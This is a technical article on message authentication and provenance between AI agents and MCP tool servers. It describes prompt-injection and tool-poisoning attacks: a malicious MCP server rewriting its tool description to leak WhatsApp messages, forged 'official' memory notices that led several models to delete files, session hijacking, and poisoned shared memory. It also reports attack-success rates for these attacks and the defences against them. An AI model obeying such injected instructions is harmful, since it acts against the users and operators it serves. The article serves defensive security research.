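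For the refund, A hashes the request body, puts the hash in a header, and signs that header together with the HTTP method, B's address, the time and a nonce. B fetches A's public key from A's domain, recomputes the hash and checks the signature. If the amount has been changed, the hashes won't match. The time and nonce let B reject old or repeated requests, as long as it keeps a list of recent nonces.

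RFC 9421 lets the sender choose which parts of a message to sign. A signature that leaves out the hash of the body is still valid, but it does not protect the body's contents, such as a payment amount. The receiver therefore has to require that the parts it relies on are signed. The receiver also depends on the sender's domain, since whoever controls the domain can publish a different key.

The signature covers a single hop. If A passes the task to a third agent, that agent writes a new request to B and signs it with its own key. B can verify the third agent's identity but must rely on that agent's unverified claims about A and Alice. ANP gives better authenticity and freshness than MCP or A2A on their own, but provenance across several agents would need another mechanism.

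### Three weaknesses in MCP's first text

*Breaking the Protocol* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) examines the MCP specification as it stood in December 2024 and identifies three weaknesses that careful programming of a single server could not remove. The specification has had four revisions since its first release, so each claim needs checking against the current text.

In the Model Context Protocol, a server listed its features when a client connected, and no outside authority confirmed the list. Maloyan and Namiot add that a server could announce one feature and later use another. In their example the server declares sampling, but under the protocol's June 2025 text the client declares that feature.

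Servers now describe themselves through a discovery call, but there is still no third party that vouches for the description. A tool called "look up order" and marked as read-only might issue refunds. Model Context Protocol (2025) therefore requires clients to distrust such marks unless they trust the server, but leaves each client to decide on what basis to trust it. Using an unannounced feature has become harder, at least for sampling, because the client now states in each request whether it supports sampling.

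**Server prompts can pass as the user's.** Sampling lets a server send a prompt to the client, which runs it on its language model and returns the answer. The prompt carries the role "user", the same label as text the user types. Maloyan and Namiot examined Claude Desktop, Cursor and Continue and found that none showed users which prompts came from a server.

In the current text, Model Context Protocol's *Sampling* (2026), the label is unchanged. Like the June 2025 text, it recommends but does not require that applications let a person review each request. When sampling involves tools, the server also supplies the history of the exchange, including the model's earlier replies. The client should validate this content, but no rule requires it to compare those replies with what its model wrote. A dishonest server might therefore invent a reply in which the model has already agreed to a refund.

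MCP's maintainers have also limited the problem by restricting when a server can send a sampling request. Servers used to be able to send one at any time. Model Context Protocol's *Require Server requests to be associated with Client requests* allows it only while the server is handling a request from the client. The July revision builds this rule into the message format by making the sampling request an interim answer to the client's call. The rule probably changed little in practice, since its author searched GitHub and found only one program that broke it, which the author had written.

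The same revision deprecated sampling, so new software should not adopt it, but it will stay in the specification for at least twelve months. Removing it would not fully end the confusion of roles. MCP servers can also supply ready-made prompts, for instance for reviewing code, and Model Context Protocol (2026) shows that these arrive with the role "user" too. The risk from these prompts is lower if the user picked the prompt from a menu, since she at least knows that she asked for it.

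A host can connect to many servers, and text from all of them ends up in one context window. Text from a weather server can therefore influence the requests the model sends to a payment server. Maloyan and Namiot accept that this is partly deliberate, because users want tools to work together, but they object that users have no standard way to set limits.

This weakness, the most serious of the three, remains. The host knows which connection each result came from, and the result may now carry the server's name. But the July changelog has no rule for keeping these labels attached to the text that the model reads, and a label would not stop the model from following instructions in that text.

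The NSA describes a demonstration by the security company Invariant Labs that exploited this mixing. A user had connected a trusted WhatsApp server and a malicious one to the same client. The malicious server's tool description contained instructions that led the model to leak the user's messages, without the malicious server ever contacting WhatsApp. The server had shown a harmless description at installation and changed it after its second use, so reviewing the description at installation would not have revealed the attack.

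Maloyan and Namiot also propose a fix, AttestMCP, which adds capability certificates and a MAC on each message. Every message from the malicious server above would have passed the MAC check.

### How 119 servers became nearly 2,000

*Exposing the Unseen*, a study by Goldberg at the security company Knostic, identified 1,862 MCP servers using Shodan, a search engine for machines connected to the internet, and the team's own programs. The team checked 119 of them by hand, and all 119 listed their tools to a caller without credentials. This study is the source of the frequently repeated claim that researchers scanned nearly 2,000 MCP servers and found that every one lacked authentication.

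The team tested about 6 percent of the servers. Goldberg's introduction added to the confusion by describing all the discovered servers as insecure. The press announcement carried by CIO Influence gives the sample size correctly, but the summary of a later article by Gentyala (2026) for CSO Online, a security magazine, omits this qualification and states that Knostic found 1,862 unauthenticated servers.

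If the 119 sampled servers were chosen at random, then with 95 percent confidence fewer than 3 percent of the 1,862 would have refused to list their tools. The larger doubt is whether the 1,862 are representative. A scanner recognises an MCP server by its replies, and a server that rejects unauthenticated requests reveals less about what it is. Protected servers were therefore probably less likely to be counted. Knostic also acknowledges that the scan could not reach servers on private networks.

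A server that lists its tools openly may still restrict who can use them. Model Context Protocol (2026) allows a server to show different tools to different callers, depending on their permissions. For example, a company might offer its weather lookup to everyone but reserve refunds for callers with a token. A scan that checks whether servers list tools without credentials would count this server as unauthenticated.

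Later scans found more servers, with different criteria:

- TrendAI's *MCP Security* counted 492 servers with neither client authentication nor encryption.
- Bitsight, a company that rates cyber risk, found roughly 1,000 without authorization, as SiliconANGLE (2025) reported in December.
- Censys, which maps the internet by scanning it, found 12,520 exposed servers at 8,758 addresses, according to Backlist's *Censys found 12,520 exposed MCP servers* (2026), a summary from May.

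The number of open servers very likely grew, but the figures of 492 and 12,520 are not directly comparable. "No authentication and no encryption" is a stricter test than "reachable without credentials", and the companies identified servers differently. Censys also notes that developers generally meant MCP servers to run locally or inside a trusted network. Many of the open ones may be exposed by mistake, including test machines with nothing of value on them.

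Trend Micro's *Hunt Them All* examined source code instead, and estimated that 600 to 1,650 of more than 19,000 MCP server repositories (3.1 to 8.6 percent) contain exploitable flaws. This is consistent with the scans, because someone can install faultless code without setting a password, and a flawed repository may have no users.

### Two failures in detail

CVE-2025-6515 is a flaw in oatpp-mcp, which adds MCP to the C++ web framework Oat++. The security company JFrog found the flaw and described it in 2025. At the time, an MCP server gave each client a session ID and used it to send replies to the right client. The MCP specification advised developers to make these IDs unique and hard to guess, but oatpp-mcp used the session object's memory address, which the computer can reuse for a later session.

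1. The attacker opens and closes many sessions and records their IDs.
2. A's client connects, and the server gives it a session at one of the recorded addresses.
3. The attacker sends the server a request with that ID.
4. The server delivers its reply to A over A's own connection.

If A has just asked for a software package to process images, the attacker can try to get a malicious package into the answer. JFrog calls this prompt hijacking. Message authenticity fails because the server treats the attacker's request as A's, not because of any fault in A's model. TLS does not prevent this, because the reply comes from the right server over an intact connection.

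The July revision removed session IDs from the protocol, which closes this route. Servers that need to keep state between calls now create a handle, such as a basket number, and the model passes it back as an ordinary argument. A developer who makes handles guessable and does not check who presents them will recreate the flaw.

Moltbook, which opened in January 2026, is a social network on which AI agents post and reply to one another. Researchers at the security company Wiz found a database key in the code that the site sent to every visitor. Such a key can be harmless if the database limits what its holder may do, but Moltbook had not set those limits, so anyone could read and change the data.

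Wiz reported that Moltbook's database exposed about 1.5 million agents' access tokens, 35,000 email addresses and private messages between agents. An outsider with an agent's token could post in that agent's name. The researchers also altered existing posts, so even a post from the right account might not contain what its agent had written. Moltbook's operators fixed the problem within hours of hearing about it.

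Authenticity and provenance both failed here. The 1.5 million agents belonged to only about 17,000 people, and the site had no way to tell whether an agent or a person with a script had written a post. An agent that read the site for advice could not verify who had written it. Signatures would have limited the damage. If each agent had kept a private key and signed its posts, the database would have needed only public keys, and readers who had obtained those keys elsewhere could have detected altered posts. They still could not have told whether a model or a person was using the key.

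One developer chose a bad identifier, and another left a database open. Neither case depended on the kind of subtle cryptographic error that ProVerif finds.

### Why there is no failure rate

A specification shows which behaviors are required and which are optional. A fully compliant MCP server may accept callers without credentials, and a compliant A2A agent may send unsigned results, but the specifications don't show how many do. A rule can go unused for a year, as WorkOS reports of audience checks, and a company can add signatures that no specification requires or recommends.

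Incidents show that a failure can happen outside a laboratory and how it happens. They become public because someone looked for them and, usually, was able to publish. Security companies search well-known products on the open internet, so they will rarely see a forged request between two agents inside a bank. The bank may not notice it either, since many MCP installations keep minimal logs or none, according to the NSA.

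Calculating a failure rate requires the number of failures and the number of exchanges in which one could have occurred, and nobody has published either figure. The Model Context Protocol project reports close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits, but automated build systems download the same package many times, and one installation may handle a single call or millions. Dividing Censys's 12,520 servers by a download count would therefore be meaningless. Experiments can supply a denominator because the researcher decides how many attacks to run.

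## Message authentication tested against attacks

A message authentication code (MAC) or a signature protects only the data that the sender feeds into it. *MCP Does Not Stand for Misuse Cryptography Protocol* (2025) notes that MCP requires neither, so many implementers add their own. They must then choose which parts of a message to cover, and an attacker can exploit whatever they leave out.

### What the code has to cover

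Suppose agent A asks payment service B to refund $120 on order 81, and the request passes through a dishonest gateway that handles the decrypted traffic. The table shows what the gateway can do when A's authentication code or signature does not cover a field.

| Missing field | Attack that opens |
|---|---|
| Sender | Where several agents share a key, present another agent's request as A's |
| Recipient | Send the request to a second payment service that also accepts A's signature, so that both pay |
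| Session | Move the request into another user's session, where different permissions apply |
| Method or tool | Keep the order and amount, but change "check refund" to "issue refund" |
| Arguments | Change 120 dollars to 1,200 |
| Time | Hold the request back and deliver it next week |
| Nonce | Deliver it a second time while its timestamp is still acceptable |

The key can replace some of these fields. If only A and B hold the key and they change it every session, a valid code already identifies the pair and the session. But it does not show which of them sent the message, so an attacker could send A's message back to A as if B had written it. A signed message needs the recipient's name even more, because anyone with A's public key can verify it.

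The sender also has to join the fields unambiguously. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, a doctoral thesis, gives this formula for a tool call:

tag = HMAC(K, session ‖ tool ‖ hash(arguments))

HMAC is a standard way to build a MAC from a hash function. K is the session key, and ‖ joins the fields, putting each field's length before it. Without the lengths, session "s1" with tool "2pay" and session "s12" with tool "pay" would both become "s12pay" and get the same tag.

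The tag formula does not include the time or nonce, so two identical refund calls in one session get identical tags. Maloyan's software has a separate replay check that uses the time and nonce. But unless something else protects the nonce, the gateway can copy a request, write a new nonce next to the old tag, and have B pay the refund again.

### Whom the code convinces

Suppose the refund turns out to be wrong and A denies having asked for it. A valid MAC can convince B, but not an auditor, because B holds the same key and could have created the MAC itself. A signature can convince both, although A can still claim that somebody stole its private key.

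*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) applies signing to chains of agents, where each agent's input is the signed output of the agent before it. If a coding agent produces something it shouldn't have and alters its record of the request to justify it, the altered record no longer matches the previous agent's signature. If the agents shared a key instead, the coding agent could compute a valid authentication code for the false record. The guarantee holds only as far as the first agent in the chain whose behaviour nobody can verify.

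Speed is a weak reason to prefer a shared key over signatures. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (Acharya and Gupta, 2026) puts the time to verify a common type of signature at about half a millisecond. Maloyan and Namiot measured a median of 0.3 milliseconds for an HMAC, which uses a shared key. Both times are small compared with a language model's response time, which is typically at least several hundred milliseconds.

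### Forged records in two experiments

Leong (2026), in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, shows why the model should not check the authenticity of messages itself. The agent had a file-deletion tool and a memory that an attacker could write to. The attacker added a deletion instruction disguised as an official notice. Under a system prompt that did not forbid deletion, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro obeyed it every time. Without the official-looking header, they obeyed the same instruction in 0, 36 and 62 percent of trials, respectively.

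Those rates come from one effective wording. Across 50 varied prompts and 29 model endpoints, the average rate was between 1.2 and 20.2 percent, depending on which tool calls Leong counted. Even a model that usually refuses has no way to verify a claim of authority from the text alone.

Leong then placed a checking program outside the model. It rejected all 750 forged, altered, replayed or unsigned records before any model saw them. In another 600 trials, no agent removed a file outside the limits of its access token, although agents tried 83 times. However, an agent with a valid token caused deletions within those limits in 31 of 42 trials. Leong says the perfect scores show that the checks work as programmed, but do not estimate how they would hold up against an adaptive attacker. The paper does not include code or data, so nobody else can rerun the experiments yet.

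*SMSR* (Sharma, 2026) tests HMACs on a memory that many users share. A server adds an HMAC to each entry when the agent writes it, and the agent later ignores entries without a valid code. This reduced the success rate of attackers who wrote directly to the database from 93–100 percent to zero. But an ordinary user can still add a false company policy to the memory by telling it to the agent, because the server gives that entry a valid code.

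Sharma's answer to such users doesn't involve authentication. The agent retrieves the 20 most relevant entries, answers the question from five of them chosen at random, repeats this five times, and goes with the majority verdict. A single false entry has a 1 in 4 chance of being in any one sample. To win, it has to be in at least three of the five, and the probability of that is

Σ C(5, i) · (1/4)^i · (3/4)^(5−i) for i = 3 to 5, or about 10.4 percent.

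The measured rate was 8.0 percent over 450 trials. It was 37.8 percent when the agent had only 11 entries to draw from, because it then drew the false entry more often.

### AttestMCP and its experiment

Maloyan and Namiot's AttestMCP combines authentication with other defences. It has four main parts, plus a replay check based on timestamps and nonces:

- A **capability certificate** lists the features a server may use. Companies such as Anthropic and JetBrains would issue certificates and recognise one another's. A commercial server would prove that it controls its web domain, and the maintainer of an open-source server that they control its account at a package registry.
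- An **HMAC-SHA256 code** accompanies every message, together with the server's name, the time and a nonce.
- An **origin tag** marks sampling requests, so that the client can tell a server's prompt from the user's.
- **User approval** is necessary before data from one server can flow to another.

Once a server has shown valid credentials, the client warns the user if they are missing from any later connection, so an attacker cannot remove them unnoticed. This does not protect the client on first contact with a malicious server that never claimed to support AttestMCP. During the transition, clients would accept such a server with a warning.

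The experiment used 847 attack scenarios. Maloyan and Namiot adapted 710 of them from InjecAgent and AgentDojo, existing collections of attacks on agents, and wrote 137 to cover sampling and attacks across servers. They ran the scenarios on five MCP servers: one each for files, Git repositories, databases and Slack, and one they built to misbehave. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, all from 2024, so the rates may be quite different for current models.

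Attacks succeeded in 52.8 percent of cases with plain MCP and in 12.4 percent with the AttestMCP extension. AttestMCP added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per message when the client had to check a certificate first, and 2.4 milliseconds when the client had already stored the result of that check.

| Attack | Plain MCP | AttestMCP | Does it need a forged message? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions hidden in retrieved content | 47.8% | 18.4% | No, an honest server delivers them |
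| Manipulated tool responses | 52.1% | 14.2% | No, the malicious server sends its own response |
| Attacks across servers | 61.3% | 8.7% | Only if one server poses as another |
| Prompts through sampling | 67.2% | 11.3% | No, the server sends the prompt under its own name |

### How much of the gain comes from authentication

Maloyan and Namiot did not test AttestMCP with authentication alone, so the MAC's exact contribution can't be separated from their results. The last column of the table suggests that it was small. The attackers in the experiment control a server or plant text in a document that a server retrieves. In most of these attacks the sender is who it claims to be, so the MAC check passes.

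The thesis supports this reading, since Maloyan calls a permission table, not the HMAC, the "main defense mechanism". In the thesis version of AttestMCP, the software records in this table which tools the agent may call in a session, and with which arguments, before the agent reads anything untrusted. Nothing the agent reads later can add to the table. The HMAC has the narrower purpose of stopping a malicious server from forging messages from the client or from another server. The key is stored outside the model's context window, so an injected instruction can't make the model reveal it.

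The figures for isolation are harder to interpret. Maloyan and Namiot measured three settings for data flows between servers:

| Setting | Attack success | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No isolation (plain MCP) | 61.3% | 94.2% |
| User approves each flow | 31.7% | 87.4% |
| No flows between servers | 8.7% | 61.8% |

AttestMCP's stated default is user approval, which would let 31.7 percent of attacks across servers succeed. The evaluation reports 8.7 percent for AttestMCP, exactly the figure for strict isolation. Other parts of AttestMCP might explain the difference, but a simpler explanation is that the evaluation used strict isolation or reused its result. Under strict isolation, users lose about a third of the tasks that plain MCP completes. Replacing 8.7 percent with 31.7 percent raises the simple average of the four AttestMCP rates from about 13 to about 19 percent.

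The overall figures are also slightly inconsistent with the published rates for each attack. Any mix of the four attack types that gives the reported 52.8 percent for plain MCP gives at least 13.8 percent for AttestMCP, but the reported figure is 12.4 percent.

Even the 31.7 percent figure depends on users reading every approval request carefully, and Maloyan and Namiot concede that people may get used to clicking "Allow". In their tests, simply telling the model not to pass data between servers without the user's confirmation lowered attack success from 61.3 to 47.2 percent.

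No independent team appears to have repeated the experiment. The thesis reports a fall from 53.7 to 12.4 percent with the same three models and number of scenarios. The 53.7 percent figure is a simple average of three attack types, without sampling. The thesis also attributes the improvement to a larger package, which runs agent-written code in an isolated container. MCP-Secure-Suite's *Test Results* come from a separate project with similar message headers. Its software rejects a forged code, a reused nonce and a timestamp 40 seconds old. But its comparison of attack rates uses one well-known injection phrase, which a text filter removes, so it is weak evidence about other attacks.

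AttestMCP's result is therefore evidence for a package of defences, and most of the reduction probably came from parts other than the MAC.

### Signed tool definitions

A server can also sign the description of a tool. Acharya and Gupta propose a signed record for each tool, containing a hash of its definition, its version, the time, and a hash of the other software it depends on. Before every call, the client would do the following:

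1. Verify the signature with the server's public key.
2. Compare the hash of the current definition with the one the user approved.
3. Check that the version number has not gone backwards.
4. Compare the dependency hash with a list of known good values.

In the WhatsApp attack described earlier, a server replaced its harmless tool description with a malicious one after the user had approved it. The second check would catch this, but a signature alone would not, because the server could sign the new description with its own key. None of the checks would catch a description that was already malicious when the user approved it.

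Acharya and Gupta acknowledge that a server can keep the same description and change the code behind it. A client that uses a remote server sees neither the code nor its dependencies, so it has to trust the server about both. They have not built the system, and their claim that the full framework covers 91 percent of threats comes from a theoretical count of attack types (21 of 23), not from tests.

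A tool can still leak data when its code is signed as well. In *Signed, Sealed, Leaked*, Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues (2026) built a validly signed tool that reads text from scanned documents, but also keeps a salary sheet from an earlier call and attaches it to its next request to its text-recognition service. The service is an approved destination, though not for salary data. The researchers tested the tool against Meta's MCPGuard-Dynamic, which limits the files and network addresses a tool can reach. In its stronger configurations, MCPGuard-Dynamic blocked every attempt to send data to an unapproved address. In three trials under each of seven configurations, it never stopped the leak through the approved service.

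Aun and colleagues' own defence limits what the tool can see by running each call in fresh copies of the tool, each given only the data that its destination may have. They detected no leaks in 153 attack runs, while the alternatives leaked in 5.9 to 74.5 percent of runs. The guarantee holds only if the copies are isolated, and it doesn't cover leaks through timing or harmful commands to a permitted destination.

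### Admitting a tool server

A host can also check a server before using any of its tools. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) describes a system for doing this in Enclawed, the agent software that Metere's company develops. A server publishes a signed document that gives its identity and the most sensitive class of data it may handle. The host checks that it knows the signing key, that the key has not expired, and that the key's owner may vouch for that class of data. It then verifies the signature and checks that the server's class is high enough for the task.

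In an early version of this system, the signed document wasn't tied to a host, so another server could present a copy of it. Metere's own tests exposed this, and the signed part can now include a list of permitted hosts. The list is optional, and a document without one is still accepted from any address.

Enclawed keeps a fixed list of permitted tools for each admitted server and refuses calls to any other tool before the request leaves the machine. Google's Gmail server publishes no signed document, so Enclawed uses a signed extension instead, which lists the Gmail tools the agent may use. If an email containing injected instructions tells the agent to call "delete_everything", the host refuses the call even if the server offers that tool.

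Metere had a language model generate 27,025 different tool names to get past the list of permitted tools, along with 14,378 forged documents, and the software rejected all of them. This is unsurprising because the list accepts only exact matches and the model had no signing key. The tests can reveal programming errors, but they don't measure what an attacker can do with permitted tools, a threat Metere leaves to other defences. In the standard edition of Enclawed, a failed server check produces only a warning.

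Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* specification makes a similar combination of HMAC signing and replay protection with lists of allowed tools and human approval.

### When a hijacked agent signs its own request

The main objection to message authentication is that an attacker may not need to forge anything. Suppose a customer's email contains hidden instructions for A to refund 120 dollars to a different card. A's model calls the refund tool, and A's client adds the correct session, a new nonce and a valid signature, just as it would for a request that Alice wanted. Every field in the first table is present and correct, so B cannot tell the two requests apart, even with a longer key or a better signature scheme.

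Maloyan accepts this point, and Leong's 31 deletions out of 42 show it in practice. *The Envelope Layer* (2026) builds an experiment on it. The attacking agent holds a valid credential for its target's A2A endpoint and sends the target tasks as a legitimate peer would. The test covers 15 combinations of agent software and model, and runs 20 attacks on each for a given attack method and warning label. The channel delivers every prompt intact, so the only defence is how the receiving agent handles it.

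Defenders of authentication reply that other controls depend on it. If A signed the bad refund, investigators can start with what A had read. B can stop accepting A's key without cutting off other agents. B can also limit A to refunds of up to 200 dollars, but only if it can tell A's requests from those of other agents. This is a good case for authentication, but tracing the request and revoking the key happen after the first bad refund. Only the limit could prevent that refund, and it doesn't in this example because the refund is for 120 dollars.

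A tighter limit has to come from something the attacker cannot influence. In *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026), a language model lists the permitted calls once per task, using only the user's request and the list of tools. Ordinary code then checks each call against this plan. Hidden instructions arrive after the plan is written, so they cannot change it. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) likewise holds that outside text may influence which call an agent proposes but does not give that call permission to run.

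Listing the permitted tools is often not enough. *ToolFence* (2026) describes a user who asks an agent to pay the recipient named in a bill, while a malicious message supplies another account number. The agent calls the right payment tool with the wrong account. ToolFence therefore ties the account number to the bill and checks it before the payment goes out. A plan can also be too strict, because an agent that has to attach a file to an email may first need to search a cloud drive and open several files, and nobody can list all those steps in advance.

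Another option is to ask the user to approve the exact action. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) binds the user's approval to the specific effect of a call and has her confirm it with a passkey, a login key usually stored on her own device. For the refund, Alice would see the order, the amount and the card, and A could not use her approval for a different card. The software takes 3.4 milliseconds to verify an approval, excluding network delays and the time Alice needs to decide. Asking her each time is practical for occasional large payments, but a company that handles hundreds of small refunds a day would probably let A make most of them on its own. B would then again have to rely on A's statement that Alice had approved them.

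## Tracing claims to recorded events: a benchmark of false messages

When B relies on A's statement that Alice approved a refund, it would help to know where A got it. Often A's own software cannot determine this. The context window is one continuous text that may hold Alice's note, the customer's email, an order record and the output of a test run, and the model draws on all of them at once. The sentence "Alice approved this refund" has no link to its source, which could be Alice's note or a line in the customer's email.

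### Labels on incoming text

Computer scientists have long tracked sources with information-flow labels, which Dorothy Denning formalised in 1976. Every piece of data carries a label, and a policy states where data with that label may go. In the design by Acharya and Gupta, each tool response gets the label of the group of servers it came from. Before the agent calls a tool, software checks every argument of the call:

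label(argument) ⊑ label(destination)

The symbol ⊑ means "may flow to". Suppose a company labels its order database "restricted" and a weather service "public". If A puts a customer's address into a weather request, the check fails unless somebody has explicitly authorised that flow. Labels can also protect integrity. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) gives the goal as keeping untrusted data from influencing privileged tool calls, such as one that sets a refund amount.

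The check is easy once the argument has a label. But the model has just written the argument as new text, so the system must first determine which labels it inherits.

One option is to assume that everything the agent has read may have influenced what it writes, as *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) does. This catches even paraphrases and coded references, but it also causes label creep. Once A has read a customer's email, everything it writes counts as untrusted, including its report of Alice's genuine approval. B then has to refuse nearly every request or ignore the label.

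The other option is to pass on a label only where the source's words reappear, but this fails when the text is paraphrased. *Beyond Single-Agent Alignment* (2026) calls the problem semantic laundering. In its example, a note about a bug in "Project Titan", which is covered by a confidentiality agreement, becomes a note about a "flagship project" and finally "Improved login security". The last version still reports the same event, but a keyword filter finds nothing in it to label.

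Acharya and Gupta, whose design is still unbuilt, label whole messages and concede that finer tracking through a language model is intractable.

### Tracking a source after a paraphrase

*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen et al., 2026) describes two further difficulties. First, a source can influence a decision without any of its words appearing in the result. For example, an email marked "urgent" might make A skip a check, even if the refund request contains nothing from the email. Second, an agent can store a note in its memory and use it days later, after the software has discarded the labels.

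The program NeuroTaint examines an agent's log after the run, looking for copied text and passages with a similar meaning. If it finds neither, it asks a language model whether the agent would have made the same call without the suspect source. NeuroTaint does not rerun the agent, so the answer is only one model's prediction of what another would have done.

Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on 400 scenarios they created. In 200 of them, untrusted content reached or influenced a sensitive tool call. NeuroTaint found 187 of these flows and raised 16 false alarms. FIDES, an earlier system that enforces labels while the agent runs, found 108 and raised 106 false alarms. These results may overstate NeuroTaint's advantage, because FIDES raised no alarms in four of the 20 agent frameworks. Those four frameworks account for 40 of its 92 misses, which looks more like a problem with the set-up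 than a limit of labels.

Ten of NeuroTaint's 13 misses involved repeated paraphrasing or a delay in memory, so even a tracker designed for rewritten text fails to trace some of it. NeuroTaint also runs after the fact, so it can help explain a bad refund but can't prevent it.

Even with a perfect tracker, B would have to trust A to report the labels, because they are in A's software. The labels would also show only where a sentence came from, and a trusted source can be wrong.

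### A signer outside the agent's control

Proof-Carrying Messages (PCM), which Ghosh published in October 2026, requires each claim in a message to come with a record, written by someone other than the agent, of the event the claim describes. PCM does not try to follow words through a model.

The central component is the signer, a service that runs as a different user from agent A or on a different machine. It holds all the signing keys. Before every tool call, A requests permission from the signer, which records the call and then allows it, refuses it or refers it to a person. When A sends a message, the signer checks that the message names A as the sender, adds the time and a nonce, and signs it.

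PCM marks a tool result in the signer's log T1 if A ran the tool and reported the result itself, and T2 if a separate program, the executor, ran the tool and reported the result over its own authenticated connection. Only a T2 result can prove a claim. The signer sets the mark according to who connected, so A can't get a T2 mark by writing "T2" into its own report.

The log also contains approvals from people and reports from network observers, such as a proxy that monitors which hosts A connects to. The signer accepts approvals only from authenticated users. The log hides the arguments of each tool call using a keyed hash with a random salt. A can reveal the arguments of one call by sending B the salt for that call, without revealing the others.

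### Merkle trees and inclusion proofs

B has to check that a record really is in the log without downloading the log. PCM uses a Merkle tree for this, as do the public logs of web certificates. The signer hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, until one hash remains, called the root. For a log of four records r0 to r3, whose hashes are h0 to h3:

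- leaf: Li = SHA-256(0 ‖ hi)
- middle: M01 = SHA-256(1 ‖ L0 ‖ L1) and M23 = SHA-256(1 ‖ L2 ‖ L3)
- root: R = SHA-256(1 ‖ M01 ‖ M23)

The 0 and 1 prefixes stop an attacker from passing off an intermediate hash as a record. The signer signs a checkpoint containing the number of records and the root hash.

To prove that r2 is in the log, A sends B the record and an inclusion proof, which consists of the hashes L3 and M01. B computes L2 from the record, M23 from L2 and L3, and R from M01 and M23. B then compares R with the root in the signed checkpoint. If anyone has changed r2, the two roots differ.

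Each additional hash in the proof doubles the number of records the tree can hold, so a log of n records needs at most ⌈log₂ n⌉ hashes. For one million records, which is just under 2²⁰, the proof has at most 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. PCM writes each hash as 44 characters of text, for a total of 880 characters. Sending the hashes of all one million records would take 32 megabytes. *Right to History* (2026), which describes another log for agents, uses a Merkle tree instead of a hash chain for the same reason. In a chain, each record contains the previous record's hash, and the work of checking grows in proportion to the length of the log.

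A dishonest signer could keep two versions of its log and show one to B and the other to an auditor, and an inclusion proof would not reveal this. PCM therefore allows for witnesses, outside parties that countersign a checkpoint only if it extends every checkpoint they have seen.

What goes into the log also matters. *Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability for Cross-Organization Agent Messaging* (2026) builds its tree from the messages. A proof from that tree would settle what A wrote to B, but not whether it was true.

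### Four claims and three results

PCM supports only four kinds of claim, each with fixed rules for checking it.

| Claim | Proven | Unproven | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests passed | An executor recorded that exactly this command ran and succeeded | A reported the result itself | The executor recorded a failure, or the command can succeed whatever the tests do |
| A person approved a call | The log links the approval to the call and shows who approved it | The evidence doesn't reveal enough to tell whether the approval covers this request | The approval is for something else, or an agent gave it |
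| A reached a host | An observer recorded a connection, or an executor recorded a successful request | The record shows only an attempt | No record mentions the host |
| A wrote a file | An executor recorded a write of exactly these contents to this path | The recorded path is incomplete and may or may not match | The contents differ |

A claim without evidence is normally unproven, but a claim that is worthless as stated fails with or without evidence. For example, PCM rejects the command `pytest || true` as proof of passing tests because it reports success even when every test fails.

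The rule for approvals is strict because agents choose the names of their own calls. A could name a harmless file-reading call "refund-81-approved", get Alice to approve it, and then truthfully say that she approved "refund-81-approved". An early draft of PCM accepted such a claim. The current version requires linked records of the call, the question the signer put to Alice, and her answer. A can also state that the approval covers the present request, and B's software then compares the approval with the request.

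B's software combines the results into a verdict on the whole message. It rejects the message if any claim fails, or if the signature, permissions or replay check fails. If nothing fails but some claim is unproven, the verdict is "accept-unproven", and B should treat that claim as resting only on A's word. The verdict is "accept" only if nothing fails and nothing is unproven.

A dishonest agent can therefore turn many failed claims into unproven ones by leaving out the evidence. B can prevent that by listing the claims it requires for each type of request and rejecting messages that do not prove them.

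### The refund, step by step

The refund example shows how the parts fit together. PCM counts money in cents, so 120 dollars is 12,000.

1. A asks the signer for permission to request refunds on order 81. The signer records the call and asks Alice, and she approves. These are three of the nine records in the log.
2. The signer issues a grant, a signed permission that names Alice as its origin. It lets A request refunds on order 81 of up to 20,000 cents for one hour, and A may not pass it on.
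3. A writes its request for 12,000 cents. It attaches the grant and the claim that Alice approved, with the three records and a proof of four hashes for each.
4. The signer adds the time and a nonce, and signs the whole message.
5. B checks the signature against the signer's public key, which it already has.
6. B checks that the request has the expected fields, that the message is addressed to B, and that B has not seen the nonce before.
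7. B checks the grant. The same signer issued it, A is its subject, it had not expired when the signer signed the message, the order is 81, and 12,000 is below 20,000.
8. B recomputes the root from each of the three records. It then checks that they belong together, that the approver was Alice, and that her approval led to this grant.

Everything matches, so the verdict is "accept". B needs no contact with A, Alice or the signer during the check. Small changes to the message alter the verdict:

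| Change | Verdict |
|---|---|
| A adds that the refund tests passed, on its own report | Accept-unproven |
| A adds the same claim with an executor's record | Accept |
| A asks for 500 dollars | Reject |
| One digit of a record's hash is wrong | Reject |
| A cites Alice's approval of a 5-dollar payment for one of 120 dollars | Reject |

In the original example, A also says that it fetched the order from a particular web service. PCM could prove that A reached the service, but not what the service replied, so B still has to look up the order itself to find out what the customer bought.

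Grants can also pass from agent to agent. If Alice had allowed it, A could ask the signer for a narrower grant for a third agent, for example with a limit of 100 dollars. The signer refuses to issue a wider one, and B checks every grant in the chain again. This gives B a fixed upper limit even if each agent along the way has reworded Alice's wishes. The grants don't restrict anything Alice left open. If refund requests had a field for the card and her grant did not mention it, a hijacked A could send the money to a different card.

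### The proved properties

Ghosh proves several properties of PCM in written arguments, assuming an attacker who fully controls the sending agent.

| Property | Guarantee when B's checks succeed |
|---|---|
| Origin | The signer signed this exact message on behalf of A |
| Sound evidence | Every record B received is in the signer's log and belongs to A's session |
| No self-attestation | A's own reports never make a claim proven |
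| Approval | The named person approved this request, or the grant behind it |
| Narrowing authority | The request stays within what a person approved, after any number of delegations |
| Single acceptance | B accepts each message at most once, even after a restart |

The proofs assume that nobody can forge the signatures or find two inputs with the same hash, that the signer follows its rules, and that executors and observers report what really happened. They also assume that the signer's and receiver's clocks roughly agree and that all copies of a receiver share one memory of past messages.

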